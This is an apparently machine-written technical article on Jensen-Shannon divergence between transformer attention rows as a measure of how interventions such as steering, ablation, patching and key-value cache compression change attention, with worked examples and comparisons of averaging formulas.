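# Jensen-Shannon divergence between attention distributions as a measure of how an intervention changes a transformer's attention

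## Attention heads, interventions and the two kinds of change

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetric, bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Language model researchers sometimes apply it to attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each earlier piece of a text when it processes the current one. They usually do this to study an intervention, a deliberate change to a model's activations, weights, stored keys and values, or attention weights. The researcher runs the model on a text without the change (the baseline run) and again with it, then compares the attention weights from the two runs. Attention JSD is the average divergence between them, but there is no standard way to take that average. Many studies of interventions measure attention change in some other way, or measure only the effect on the output.

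Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first turns each input token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention block, which carries information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

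The attention and feed-forward blocks in each layer add their results to the vector already at each position. After any layer, the vector at a position is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, because what one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a later layer cancels it. A change that a researcher makes at one layer can therefore affect every later layer.

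### One head, step by step

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and training fixes all four. At each position $i$, the head receives the residual stream vector $x_i$ and multiplies it by the first three matrices to get a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$.

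The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. (A mask blocks later positions, since a model that predicts the next token must not have access to it.) The comparison is a dot product, scaled by the square root of the head's dimension $d$, and the result is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

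An attention row is the set of weights that one head at one query position gives to the tokens it can attend to. All the rows of one head on one input make up its attention pattern. For example, a head of dimension 4 at the third token of a text might have dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the three available keys. Dividing by 2, the square root of the dimension, gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, and softmax converts these into a row of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

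In the last step the head averages the value vectors, using the row as weights, and passes the average through the output matrix $W_O$:

$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, (x_j W_V W_O)$$

The vector $o_i$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$.

The right-hand form of the equation splits the head's work into two parts. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend only on queries and keys, and so on the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ (together with token positions, which many current models encode in the queries and keys). Elhage and colleagues call this part the QK circuit, and it determines where the head attends. The term $x_j W_V W_O$, which contains no query or key, is the OV circuit, and it determines what the head copies from a token and writes onward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same division in *Locate, Steer, and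 Improve*, a survey of methods for changing models from the inside, but call the parts the QK unit and OV unit.

The separation between the QK and OV circuits causes an error in very small models. In a transformer with a single attention-only layer, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Any such head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit relates "in" or "at" to the earlier token "keep", and the OV circuit relates "keep" to "mind" or "bay", but nothing in the head relates all three tokens. A given attention weight on "keep" therefore has the same effect on the prediction whichever token the head attends from.

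Larger models allow a more direct test. Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and then breaks off at a second "Aunt", continues with "Sally". Looking only at the OV circuit would show that some heads at the second "Aunt" copy information from the token "Sally", but not why they attend to "Sally" rather than another word. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced the attention scores to matches between components of the residual stream at the two positions, including a component on "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. They then scaled that component down inside the QK circuit only, for a chosen set of heads, and recorded both the prediction and the attention patterns. This changed where the heads attended, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

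The QK and OV circuits are separable within one head, but in a deep model they interact across layers. Both read from the same residual stream, and an early head's OV output contributes to the queries and keys of later heads. An intervention that doesn't directly touch any QK circuit can therefore still change attention in later layers.

### A probability distribution, but not a measure of importance

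Softmax makes every weight in an attention row non-negative and makes the row sum to 1. A discrete probability distribution only has to meet these two conditions, so the row is formally a distribution over the tokens the head can see, and any divergence between distributions applies to it. It is a distribution only in this formal sense, because the head uses the weights as proportions for mixing all the tokens, not as probabilities for drawing one at random.

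A token's attention weight can differ greatly from its share of the head's output, because $o_i$ also depends on the value vectors. Suppose the three value vectors in the example above point in the same direction after multiplication by $W_O$, with lengths 0.1, 3 and 1. The first token then receives two thirds of the attention but supplies about 7% of the head's output, while the second receives a quarter of the attention and supplies more than 80%. If the vectors point in different directions, some of them partly cancel, and the weights are an even poorer guide to each token's share.

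Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how closely attention weights match tokens' contributions to the output. They define a token's contribution as the product of its attention weight, the length of its projected value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contributions. Excluding the first token of each text raised the figure to 44.9%; that token is often an attention sink, which receives much of a head's attention but contributes little content. Because Cunningham and Cirone defined the contribution measure themselves, these low figures alone show only that two definitions differ. Their removal test is better evidence. They deleted the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest and recorded how much the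 model's predictions worsened. Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, raw attention weights gave the least reliable of the four rankings tested.

The dispute is older than today's models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mostly with recurrent networks that had a single attention layer, and compared attention weights with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. On film reviews the rank correlation averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, plausibly because a recurrent encoder mixes information from neighbouring words before attention is applied, so the weight on a position doesn't correspond to a single word. Transformers have the same problem in every layer after the first. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*,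 altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) disputed the tests used to argue that attention is not explanation, and proposed a simple diagnostic network as another way to check whether an attention distribution is valid.

Attention JSD does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. It compares two attention rows, and a difference between them means that the head mixed its tokens in different proportions. How much that difference matters depends on the value vectors.

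### Ways of changing a model

The interventions that researchers make differ in what they alter and in how long the alteration lasts.

- In steering, the researcher adds a fixed vector, the steering vector, to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction; it is often the mean activation on examples of the behaviour minus the mean on counterexamples.
- In ablation, the researcher overwrites an activation, such as the output of one head, with zeros or with its average over a dataset.
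- In activation patching, the researcher saves activations from a run on one input and inserts some of them into a run on another.
- In knowledge editing, the researcher rewrites a small part of the weights so that the model states a particular fact differently.
- In fine-tuning, the researcher continues training on new examples, which may alter weights anywhere in the model or, in targeted versions, only in selected layers, heads or neurons.
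- In compression of stored keys and values, the engineer discards or shrinks part of the cache of earlier keys and values that a model keeps while it generates text, mainly to save memory.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt, saves the outputs of its MLP blocks, inserts one of them into the run on the Colosseum prompt, and measures how much the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. The two prompts share their grammar and subject matter, so any change in the scores comes from the choice of landmark. Ablation lacks this control because it removes all the information the activation carried, relevant or not.

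Steering, ablation and patching act while the model runs, and the researcher can undo them by omitting them from the next run. Knowledge editing and fine-tuning change the model itself. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, classifies both steering and knowledge editing as causal interventions, and notes that edits to individual facts can have side effects. Whether an intervention changes the model itself matters little when comparing attention, because the baseline in both cases is the original model run on the same tokens.

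A steering vector added to the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs, whereas one added to a head's queries can affect that head only through its attention weights. For this reason, *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies steering in the queries. It measures attention change by the share of weight that leaves a head's most-attended tokens, not by JSD. A change that could act through both the QK and OV circuits may act mainly through one. In a case study of refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that steering vectors worked mainly through the OV circuit.

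### Output divergence, and two meanings of "JSD"

Most studies judge an intervention by its effect on the model's predictions. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into the next-token distribution. Output divergence is the difference between the two runs' next-token distributions at the same position.

Researchers measure the change in a model's output in several ways. One common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, averaged under the first distribution. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) turns it into a score for patching. The score is the divergence of the corrupted run from the clean run minus the divergence that remains after the patch, and it represents how much of the behaviour the patch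 restored. But the paper recommends the logit difference instead, for instance the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also recommends it, because a component that promotes both answers equally does not affect the difference. However, a logit difference covers only two tokens, so it is narrower than a divergence between whole distributions.

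JSD is a third option for outputs, and many papers use "JSD" for a divergence between next-token distributions rather than attention weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) is easy to misread on this point because its whole subject is attention heads. Dura et al. gave a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 32 arithmetic word problems under two kinds of prompt. One prompt contained a worked example with its reasoning written out (a chain of thought), and the other an example with the bare answer. They then inserted head outputs from the chain-of-thought run into the bare-answer run, just after the words "The answer is", and computed the JSD between the resulting next-token distribution and that of the chain-of-thought run. Before any patching, the JSD between the two runs averaged 0.3865 nats.

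Dura and colleagues present their results as maps with one cell for each head in each layer, which is also the natural way to display attention JSD. But each cell in their maps holds the distance that remains between two outputs after a patch to that head, and a low value counts as success. Attention JSD would not be defined between their two prompts without further choices, because the prompts contain different tokens and the attention rows do not match up. It also would not register the patch at the patched head, because Dura and colleagues replace the head's output, which the model computes after the attention row. Readers cannot tell the two measures apart by their range, since JSD in nats runs from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.693) whatever the distributions describe.

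Next-token distributions and attention distributions differ in what they assign probability to. A next-token distribution has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more. An attention row has one entry for each position the head can attend to, so at the tenth token of a text it has ten. Jain and Wallace used JSD to measure the change in attention and total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, to measure the change in output.

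Output divergence measures how much an intervention changes the model's predictions. Attention JSD, computed between matching rows on the same tokens, measures how much the intervention changes which tokens the heads attend to, or in what proportions.

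## The divergence between two attention rows

Attention JSD is an average over many pairs of rows, but its properties are easiest to see in a single pair. Let $p$ be an attention row from the baseline run and $q$ the matching row from the intervened run, so that $p_j$ and $q_j$ are their weights on token $j$.

For example, a head that can attend to three tokens might have a baseline row of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a row of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) after the intervention. The intervention has then moved 0.3 of the head's attention weight from the first token to the second.

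### From Kullback-Leibler to Jensen-Shannon

The KL divergence between the rows is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The divergence is zero when the two rows are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

KL divergence has two drawbacks for attention rows. It depends on the order of the rows, so in the example $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.208 nats and $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.234. Also, $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite if any token has weight in $p$ and none in $q$. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, but masking a token sets its weight to zero, and rounding in low-precision arithmetic can do the same. Deleting one stored key that had a weight of 0.0001 makes the KL divergence from the baseline row to the new one infinite. *Generalized Word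 Shift Graphs* (Gallagher, Frank and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem with word frequencies, where a single word missing from the reference text makes the divergence infinite.

JSD avoids both problems by comparing each row with their midpoint, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$, and averaging the two results:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(q\,\|\,m)$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ does not change the JSD. It is always finite, because each midpoint weight $m_j$ is at least half of $p_j$ and at least half of $q_j$. No ratio inside the logarithms can therefore exceed 2, and neither KL term can exceed ln 2. The maximum JSD is ln 2, about 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that the JSD reaches this maximum only when the distributions do not overlap, meaning that no token has weight in both attention rows.

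In the example the midpoint is (0.55, 0.35, 0.1), and the calculation is

$$D(p\,\|\,m) = 0.7 \ln \tfrac{0.7}{0.55} + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{0.2}{0.35} + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.1688 - 0.1119 + 0 = 0.0569$$

$$D(q\,\|\,m) = 0.4 \ln \tfrac{0.4}{0.55} + 0.5 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.35} + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx -0.1274 + 0.1783 + 0 = 0.0510$$

The average of the two is about 0.054 nats.

An equivalent formula uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, which is zero when a row puts all its weight on one token and largest when it spreads the weight evenly:

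$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q)$$

In the example, that is 0.9265 minus the average of 0.8018 and 0.9433, which is again 0.054 nats. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, which credits the measure to Rao (1982) and Lin (1991), interprets the difference as the information gained by keeping two distributions apart instead of pooling them. If someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of the two rows, draws a token with the probabilities in that row, and shows only the token, JSD is the average amount of information the token gives about the coin toss. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of information, so JSD is at most 1 bit, and here it is 0.078 bits.

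JSD is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because it can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose a head with two tokens has the row (1, 0) in the baseline run, (0.5, 0.5) under weak steering and (0, 1) under strong steering. The JSD from baseline to strong steering is 0.693 nats, but the two smaller steps are 0.216 each and total only 0.432. The square roots satisfy the inequality in this example, with 0.833 for the direct route and 0.929 for the detour. Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, showed that the square root always does, and it is called the Jensen-Shannon distance. A reported value is therefore hard to interpret if readers don't know its unit or whether it is the square root. For the three-token example, 0.054 nats, 0.078 bits and a distance of 0.232 all describe the same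 change.

### Other measures on the same two rows

| Measure | Value for the example | Possible range for attention rows |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q)$ | 0.208 nats | 0 to infinity |
| KL divergence, $D(q\,\|\,p)$ | 0.234 nats | 0 to infinity |
| JSD | 0.054 nats | 0 to 0.693 |
| Square root of JSD | 0.232 | 0 to 0.833 |
| Total variation distance | 0.300 | 0 to 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.819 | 0 to 1 (1 means identical rows) |

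Total variation distance is the easiest of these to interpret, since it is simply the share of the weight that moved. It grows in proportion to the shift. JSD grows faster: if only 0.15 moves from the first token to the second, total variation halves, but JSD falls from 0.054 to 0.015. Small shifts therefore look very small in JSD. The two measures also constrain each other. In terms of the total variation $T$, the bounds that *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* proves are

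$$\tfrac{1}{2}T^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{JSD}(p,q) \;\le\; T \ln 2$$

With $T = 0.3$, the JSD must lie between 0.045 and 0.208 nats, so the example is near the bottom of its range. A pair's position in the range depends on how much weight the affected tokens had initially.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of the rows divided by the product of their lengths. Because it multiplies weights together, the largest weights dominate it, including that of an attention sink. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) gives an example of how much a sink can affect JSD too. The paper compares heads, but the arithmetic is the same for two runs of one head. Suppose the baseline row is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), with the sink first. One intervention produces (0.70, 0.24, 0.06), which takes weight from the sink but keeps the 4:1 ratio between the other two tokens. Another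 produces (0.90, 0.02, 0.08), which leaves the sink's weight unchanged and reverses that ratio. The JSD from the baseline is 0.032 nats for the first intervention and 0.019 for the second. After removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1, it is zero for the first and 0.193 for the second. Removing the sink also reverses which intervention is the larger change by cosine similarity.

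Both calculations are valid. The full row includes the sink's share of attention and the rescaled row excludes it, but a large sink weight compresses the full-row values. When both rows give the sink the same weight $s$, their JSD equals $(1-s)$ times the JSD of the rescaled rows, as in 0.1 × 0.193 = 0.019. Papamichalis and Ruane prove more generally that if the sink has at least 0.8 of the weight in both rows, JSD stays below 0.14 nats, however the rows distribute the remaining weight. They report an average sink weight of 0.84 for Llama-3.2-1B.

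### Which tokens account for the difference

JSD is a sum over tokens, and the term for token $j$ is

$$c_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, q_j \ln \frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

Individual terms of a KL divergence can be negative, like the −0.1119 above, but $c_j$ never is. If $h(x) = -x \ln x$, then $c_j = h(m_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}h(p_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}h(q_j)$. Because $h$ is concave, its value at the midpoint $m_j$ is at least the average of its values at $p_j$ and $q_j$. Gallagher and colleagues use these terms to rank the words that distinguish two collections of text, and note that a term is zero only when the word is equally frequent in both.

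In the running example the contributions are 0.021, 0.033 and 0 nats. The second token accounts for 62% of the JSD and the first for 38%, although each changed by exactly 0.3, because the same absolute change contributes more on a token with less average weight (0.35 for the second, 0.55 for the first). The effect is strongest for a token that had no weight. Moving 0.3 from the first token to the third, with rows of (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), gives a JSD of 0.125 nats, more than twice that of the running example for the same total variation. *Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (2015), a study of word frequencies in English fiction, gives a rule for this case. An item that appears or disappears contributes exactly its average frequency in bits, which for the third token is 0.15 bits, or 0.104 nats.

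Because no contribution is negative, a list of them shows where the rows differ but not which tokens gained weight. *Divergent discourse between protests and counter-protests* (2016) compares tweets with the hashtags #BlackLivesMatter and #AllLivesMatter, and assigns each word's contribution to whichever set of tweets uses the word more. For attention rows, a researcher can print the signed difference $q_j - p_j$ next to each contribution. In the example, these differences are −0.3, +0.3 and 0. They always sum to zero, so their total can't replace JSD.

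### Token order and meaning

JSD uses the attention weights but no information about the tokens that receive them, so shuffling the tokens in the same way in both rows would not change it. Consider a head whose baseline row gives 0.6 to "doctor", 0.1 to "physician", 0.1 to "carpet" and 0.2 to a fourth token. One intervention moves 0.3 from "doctor" to "physician", and another moves 0.3 from "doctor" to "carpet". Both have a JSD of 0.074 nats. The second would probably change what the head copies, but the first might hardly change it if the value vectors of "doctor" and "physician" are similar.

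JSD also ignores the distance between token positions. If a head moves all its attention from the tenth token to the eleventh, JSD reaches its maximum, just as it would if the attention moved to the nine-hundredth. *Metric for attractor overlap* (2017) notes this property in fluid dynamics, where two sets of flow states with no cluster in common get the maximum value regardless of where the clusters lie.

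Wasserstein distance does account for how far the weight moves. It multiplies each amount of weight moved by the distance it moves, and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. This requires a distance between each pair of items. For positions, the number of tokens between them is a natural choice, but distance in meaning is harder to define. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025), which applies JSD to next-token distributions, objects that the result depends heavily on the distance chosen, since edit distance reflects spelling and embedding distance reflects a fixed similarity between words. This objection applies equally to attention rows. The paper also objects to the amount of computation needed for a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, which has less force for a row with a few hundred entries. In practice, the choice of measure does not always matter. *Mitigating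 Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation* (2025) compares the importance of image channels using both Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein measures, and reports similar trends.

A simpler remedy is to choose a set of tokens $S$ in advance and measure the change in their combined weight, or attention mass:

$$\Delta M_S = \sum_{j \in S} q_j - \sum_{j \in S} p_j$$

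If $S$ contains "doctor" and "physician", $\Delta M_S$ is zero for the first intervention above and −0.3 for the second. Unlike JSD, $\Delta M_S$ has a sign. It doesn't detect weight moving between tokens within the set, so it complements JSD but can't replace it. In the three-token example, $\Delta M_S$ is zero for the set of the first two tokens, even though 0.3 of the weight moved between them.

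Researchers choose the set to suit their question. Luo and colleagues, who use the measure to study steering, take the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of a head's attention. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) sums the weight on an instruction's tokens. Larger sets tend to receive more attention, so the raw figure needs a reference point. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares the share of attention on each kind of token with that kind's share of the available tokens. Special marker tokens gave between 5% and 6% of their attention to their own names, on average, although the names and their accompanying descriptions together made up only 2.5% of the available tokens.

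Teng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SlimKV*, a method for compressing stored keys and values, keep JSD but change what it compares. They start from two averaged attention maps, $A$ and $B$, whose entries $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ are the weights from query position $i$ to key position $j$. From each map they compute two profiles:

- The lag profile adds up all the weight at each distance $\ell = i - j$ between query and key, then rescales the totals to sum to 1.
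- The column profile adds up all the weight that each key position $j$ receives, and rescales in the same way.

They then take the JSD between the lag profiles of $A$ and $B$, and separately between the column profiles. The lag JSD rises when attention shifts from nearby to distant tokens, and the column JSD rises when attention shifts towards particular positions in the text.

SlimKV inserts "beacon" tokens into a text, each of which summarises a stretch of it. Removing position information from the beacons' keys gave a lag JSD of 0.0002 and a column JSD of 0.0030. Removing it from the keys of ordinary tokens gave 0.0062 and 0.0349, about 31 and 12 times as large. This supports the paper's claim that beacons depend less on explicit position information than ordinary tokens do.

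The small absolute values are weaker evidence that attention barely changed, because adding up rows lets opposite changes cancel. Suppose two query positions have baseline rows of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) over the same two keys, and an intervention swaps them. Each row has a JSD of 0.368 nats, but the column profile is (0.5, 0.5) before and after, so its JSD is zero. The JSD between two averaged rows is never more than the average JSD between the rows themselves, because JSD is a convex function of the pair of distributions. Briët and Harremoës (2008), in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, trace this convexity result to Gallager in 1968.

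### A closed form for masked attention

When an intervention masks some keys or deletes them from the stored cache, a researcher can calculate the JSD without running the changed model. Either change removes those keys from the softmax, and the remaining weights grow proportionally so that they still sum to 1. Fan and Tan (2026) show in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* that the JSD between the original row and the masked row depends only on $\alpha$, the total weight that the masked keys had in the original row.

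Softmax preserves the ratios between the weights of the remaining keys, so each has a new weight of $q_j = p_j/(1-\alpha)$, while the masked keys have $q_j = 0$. The two groups' contributions to the divergence can be summed separately.

1. For a masked key the midpoint is $p_j/2$, so its contribution is $\tfrac{1}{2}p_j \ln 2$. Together the masked keys contribute $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha \ln 2$.
2. For a remaining key, $p_j = (1-\alpha)q_j$, and the midpoint is $m_j = \tfrac{1}{2}(2-\alpha)q_j$. The ratios in the logarithms are therefore the same for every remaining key: $p_j/m_j = 2(1-\alpha)/(2-\alpha)$ and $q_j/m_j = 2/(2-\alpha)$.
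3. Over the remaining keys, $p_j$ sums to $1-\alpha$ and $q_j$ sums to 1. Together they contribute $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{2-\alpha} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2}{2-\alpha}$.

Adding the two groups and collecting the logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \ln 2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\ln(1-\alpha) - \frac{2-\alpha}{2}\ln(2-\alpha)$$

Masking 10% of the attention weight gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.036 nats. The masked keys contribute 0.035 of this, and rescaling the others contributes 0.001. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of weight masked, the divergence is close to $0.35\alpha$ for small $\alpha$. It reaches 0.216 nats when half the weight is masked and 0.526 nats when 90% is. The result is the same whether the masked weight belonged to one key or to fifty. For the 10% mask, KL divergence is infinite in one direction and $-\ln(1-\alpha)$, or 0.105 nats, in the other.

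Fan and Tan checked the formula on about 270,000 attention rows from GPT-2, and the largest discrepancy was 0.00000015. The formula is an algebraic identity, so this mainly confirms that their code is correct. They also compared masking strategies on texts of 1,024 tokens, keeping 32 keys per row and masking the rest. Keeping the 32 with the highest weights removed 20% of the attention on average, with a mean JSD of 0.086 nats. A fixed window of 32 tokens removed 63% (0.345 nats), and keeping 32 at random removed 97% (0.647 nats, close to the maximum). The number of masked keys is therefore a poor guide to how much a row changes.

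The mean JSD of 0.086 is higher than the value of about 0.076 that the formula gives for a row that loses the average amount of weight. The curve bends upward, so rows that lose a lot of weight raise the mean JSD by more than rows that lose little reduce it. The average masked weight alone is therefore enough to calculate a lower limit for the mean JSD, but not the mean itself.

The formula also assumes that the mask is the only change to the row, which is true in the first layer where the researcher applies it. In later layers the residual stream has changed too, which changes the scores of the remaining keys, so the researcher has to compute the JSD from the attention weights of an actual run. If a researcher sets weights to zero after the softmax without rescaling the others, the row sums to $1-\alpha$ and is no longer a distribution, so the researcher has to rescale it before computing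 the JSD.

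## Combining rows into one statistic over heads and layers

A transformer computes one attention row for each layer, head and query position, so comparing two runs on a prompt gives one JSD per row. Let $J_{\ell h i n}$ be the JSD between the baseline row and the intervened row in layer $\ell$ and head $h$, at query position $i$ of prompt $n$. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a single 100-token prompt gives 102,400 values, and 200 such prompts give more than 20 million. Researchers have to reduce these to a few numbers, and for the same pair of runs, one averaging method can give zero and another the maximum.

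### The procedure

1. Split each text into tokens once, and give both runs the same tokens.
2. Run the baseline and store every head's weights after the softmax.
3. Run the model again with the intervention and store the same weights.
4. Compute the JSD of each pair of matching rows.
5. Average the values in a stated order.

The second step usually requires a slower "eager" implementation of attention, because fast implementations compute a head's output in blocks and never write out the full attention pattern. At 32-bit precision, the patterns of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads on a 1,000-token prompt take about 4 gigabytes per run. Computing the JSDs one layer at a time avoids storing all the patterns at once.

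Replacing the attention code can change the model's behaviour, so the replacement needs checking. *Deneb-Vritra* used eager attention at 32-bit precision and compared the logits with those from the standard code on 48 test items. They differed by at most 0.00006, and the top answer was the same every time. The paper also confirmed that every head's rows sum to 1, and that overwriting a layer's activations with an exact copy changes nothing. The equivalent check for attention JSD is to run an intervention that does nothing, such as adding a steering vector of zeros, which should make every $J_{\ell h i n}$ zero.

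If every layer has the same number of heads, heads and layers can be averaged in either order. But when prompts differ in length, averaging within each prompt first gives a different result from pooling all query positions. Suppose a 10-token prompt has a mean JSD of 0.20 nats and a 90-token prompt has a mean of 0.02. Averaging the two prompt means gives 0.11, while pooling all 100 query positions gives 0.038 because the long prompt has nine times the weight of the short one.

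### Three published formulas

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, take the divergence for each head and token separately and average afterwards. They compared BERT, a model whose tokens attend to both earlier and later tokens, before and after fine-tuning. Their value for layer $\ell$ is

$$D_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{1}{W_n}\sum_{i=1}^{W_n} J_{\ell h i n}$$

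where $N$ is the number of texts, $H$ is the number of heads in a layer (16 in the version they used) and $W_n$ is the number of tokens in text $n$. The result is a profile of 24 values, one per layer, which they used to locate the change in the last layers. Each $J$ is a true JSD with a midpoint, so $D_\ell$ is always between 0 and ln 2.

*Can BERT eat RuCoLA?* (Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova, 2023) adopts this measure for models fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are acceptable. Its printed formula sums over the $K$ tokens of a sentence but still divides by $W$, which the paper does not define as a length. This is probably a notation slip, and the two formulas agree if $W$ equals $K$. But code that divided by a fixed padded length of 64 would give a 16-token sentence a quarter of its correct value.

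Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, average the heads first. They compared LLaMA models of different sizes, and compared LLaMA with versions trained further to follow instructions. If $\bar p_i$ and $\bar q_i$ are the two models' rows for word $i$, averaged over all heads in a layer, their formula for a sentence is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} \Big[ D(\bar p_i\,\|\,\bar q_i) + D(\bar q_i\,\|\,\bar p_i) \Big]$$

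What Gao and colleagues call the J-S divergence is half the sum of the two KL divergences. It does not use the midpoint distribution and has no upper limit. For the rows (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) from the previous section, it gives 0.221 nats, about four times the JSD of 0.054. The formula also sums the rows of a sentence instead of averaging them, so longer sentences tend to have higher values. Ten rows that each changed as much as the example would total 2.2 nats, more than three times the maximum of a true JSD. Values from this formula are therefore not comparable with those of Hao and colleagues, although both papers use the same name.

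Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeferKV*, a method for compressing stored keys and values, average over everything. They take one row per head at a chosen query position, average the JSDs over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads for each text, and then average over 360 combinations of model and text:

$$\bar D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} J_{\ell h n}$$

They use base-2 logarithms, so the maximum is 1 bit, and they report 1 minus the JSD as a similarity score. Their rows come from different query positions in a single uncompressed run, but the same average would also work for comparing a baseline run with an intervened run.

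### Averaging heads first can only lower the value

The convexity result from the previous section applies to heads as well as query positions, so the head-averaged JSD is never higher than the mean of the per-head JSDs. The proof uses the log-sum inequality. For non-negative numbers $a_1, \dots, a_H$ and $b_1, \dots, b_H$ with totals $A$ and $B$,

$$\sum_{h} a_h \ln\frac{a_h}{b_h} \;\ge\; A \ln\frac{A}{B}$$

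Let $p_{hj}$ and $q_{hj}$ be the weights of head $h$ on token $j$ in the two runs, let $m_{hj}$ be their midpoint, and let a bar denote an average over heads.

1. Fix a token $j$ and set $a_h = p_{hj}/H$ and $b_h = m_{hj}/H$. The totals are then $\bar p_j$ and $\bar m_j$, and the inequality becomes
$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_h p_{hj}\ln\frac{p_{hj}}{m_{hj}} \;\ge\; \bar p_j \ln\frac{\bar p_j}{\bar m_j}$$
2. Add this up over all tokens. The left side becomes the average of $D(p_h\,\|\,m_h)$ over heads, and the right side becomes $D(\bar p\,\|\,\bar m)$.
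3. Repeat both steps with $q$ in place of $p$.
4. Average the two results. Since $\bar m$ is exactly the midpoint of $\bar p$ and $\bar q$, the right side is the JSD of the averaged rows:
$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \mathrm{JSD}(p_h, q_h) \;\ge\; \mathrm{JSD}(\bar p, \bar q)$$

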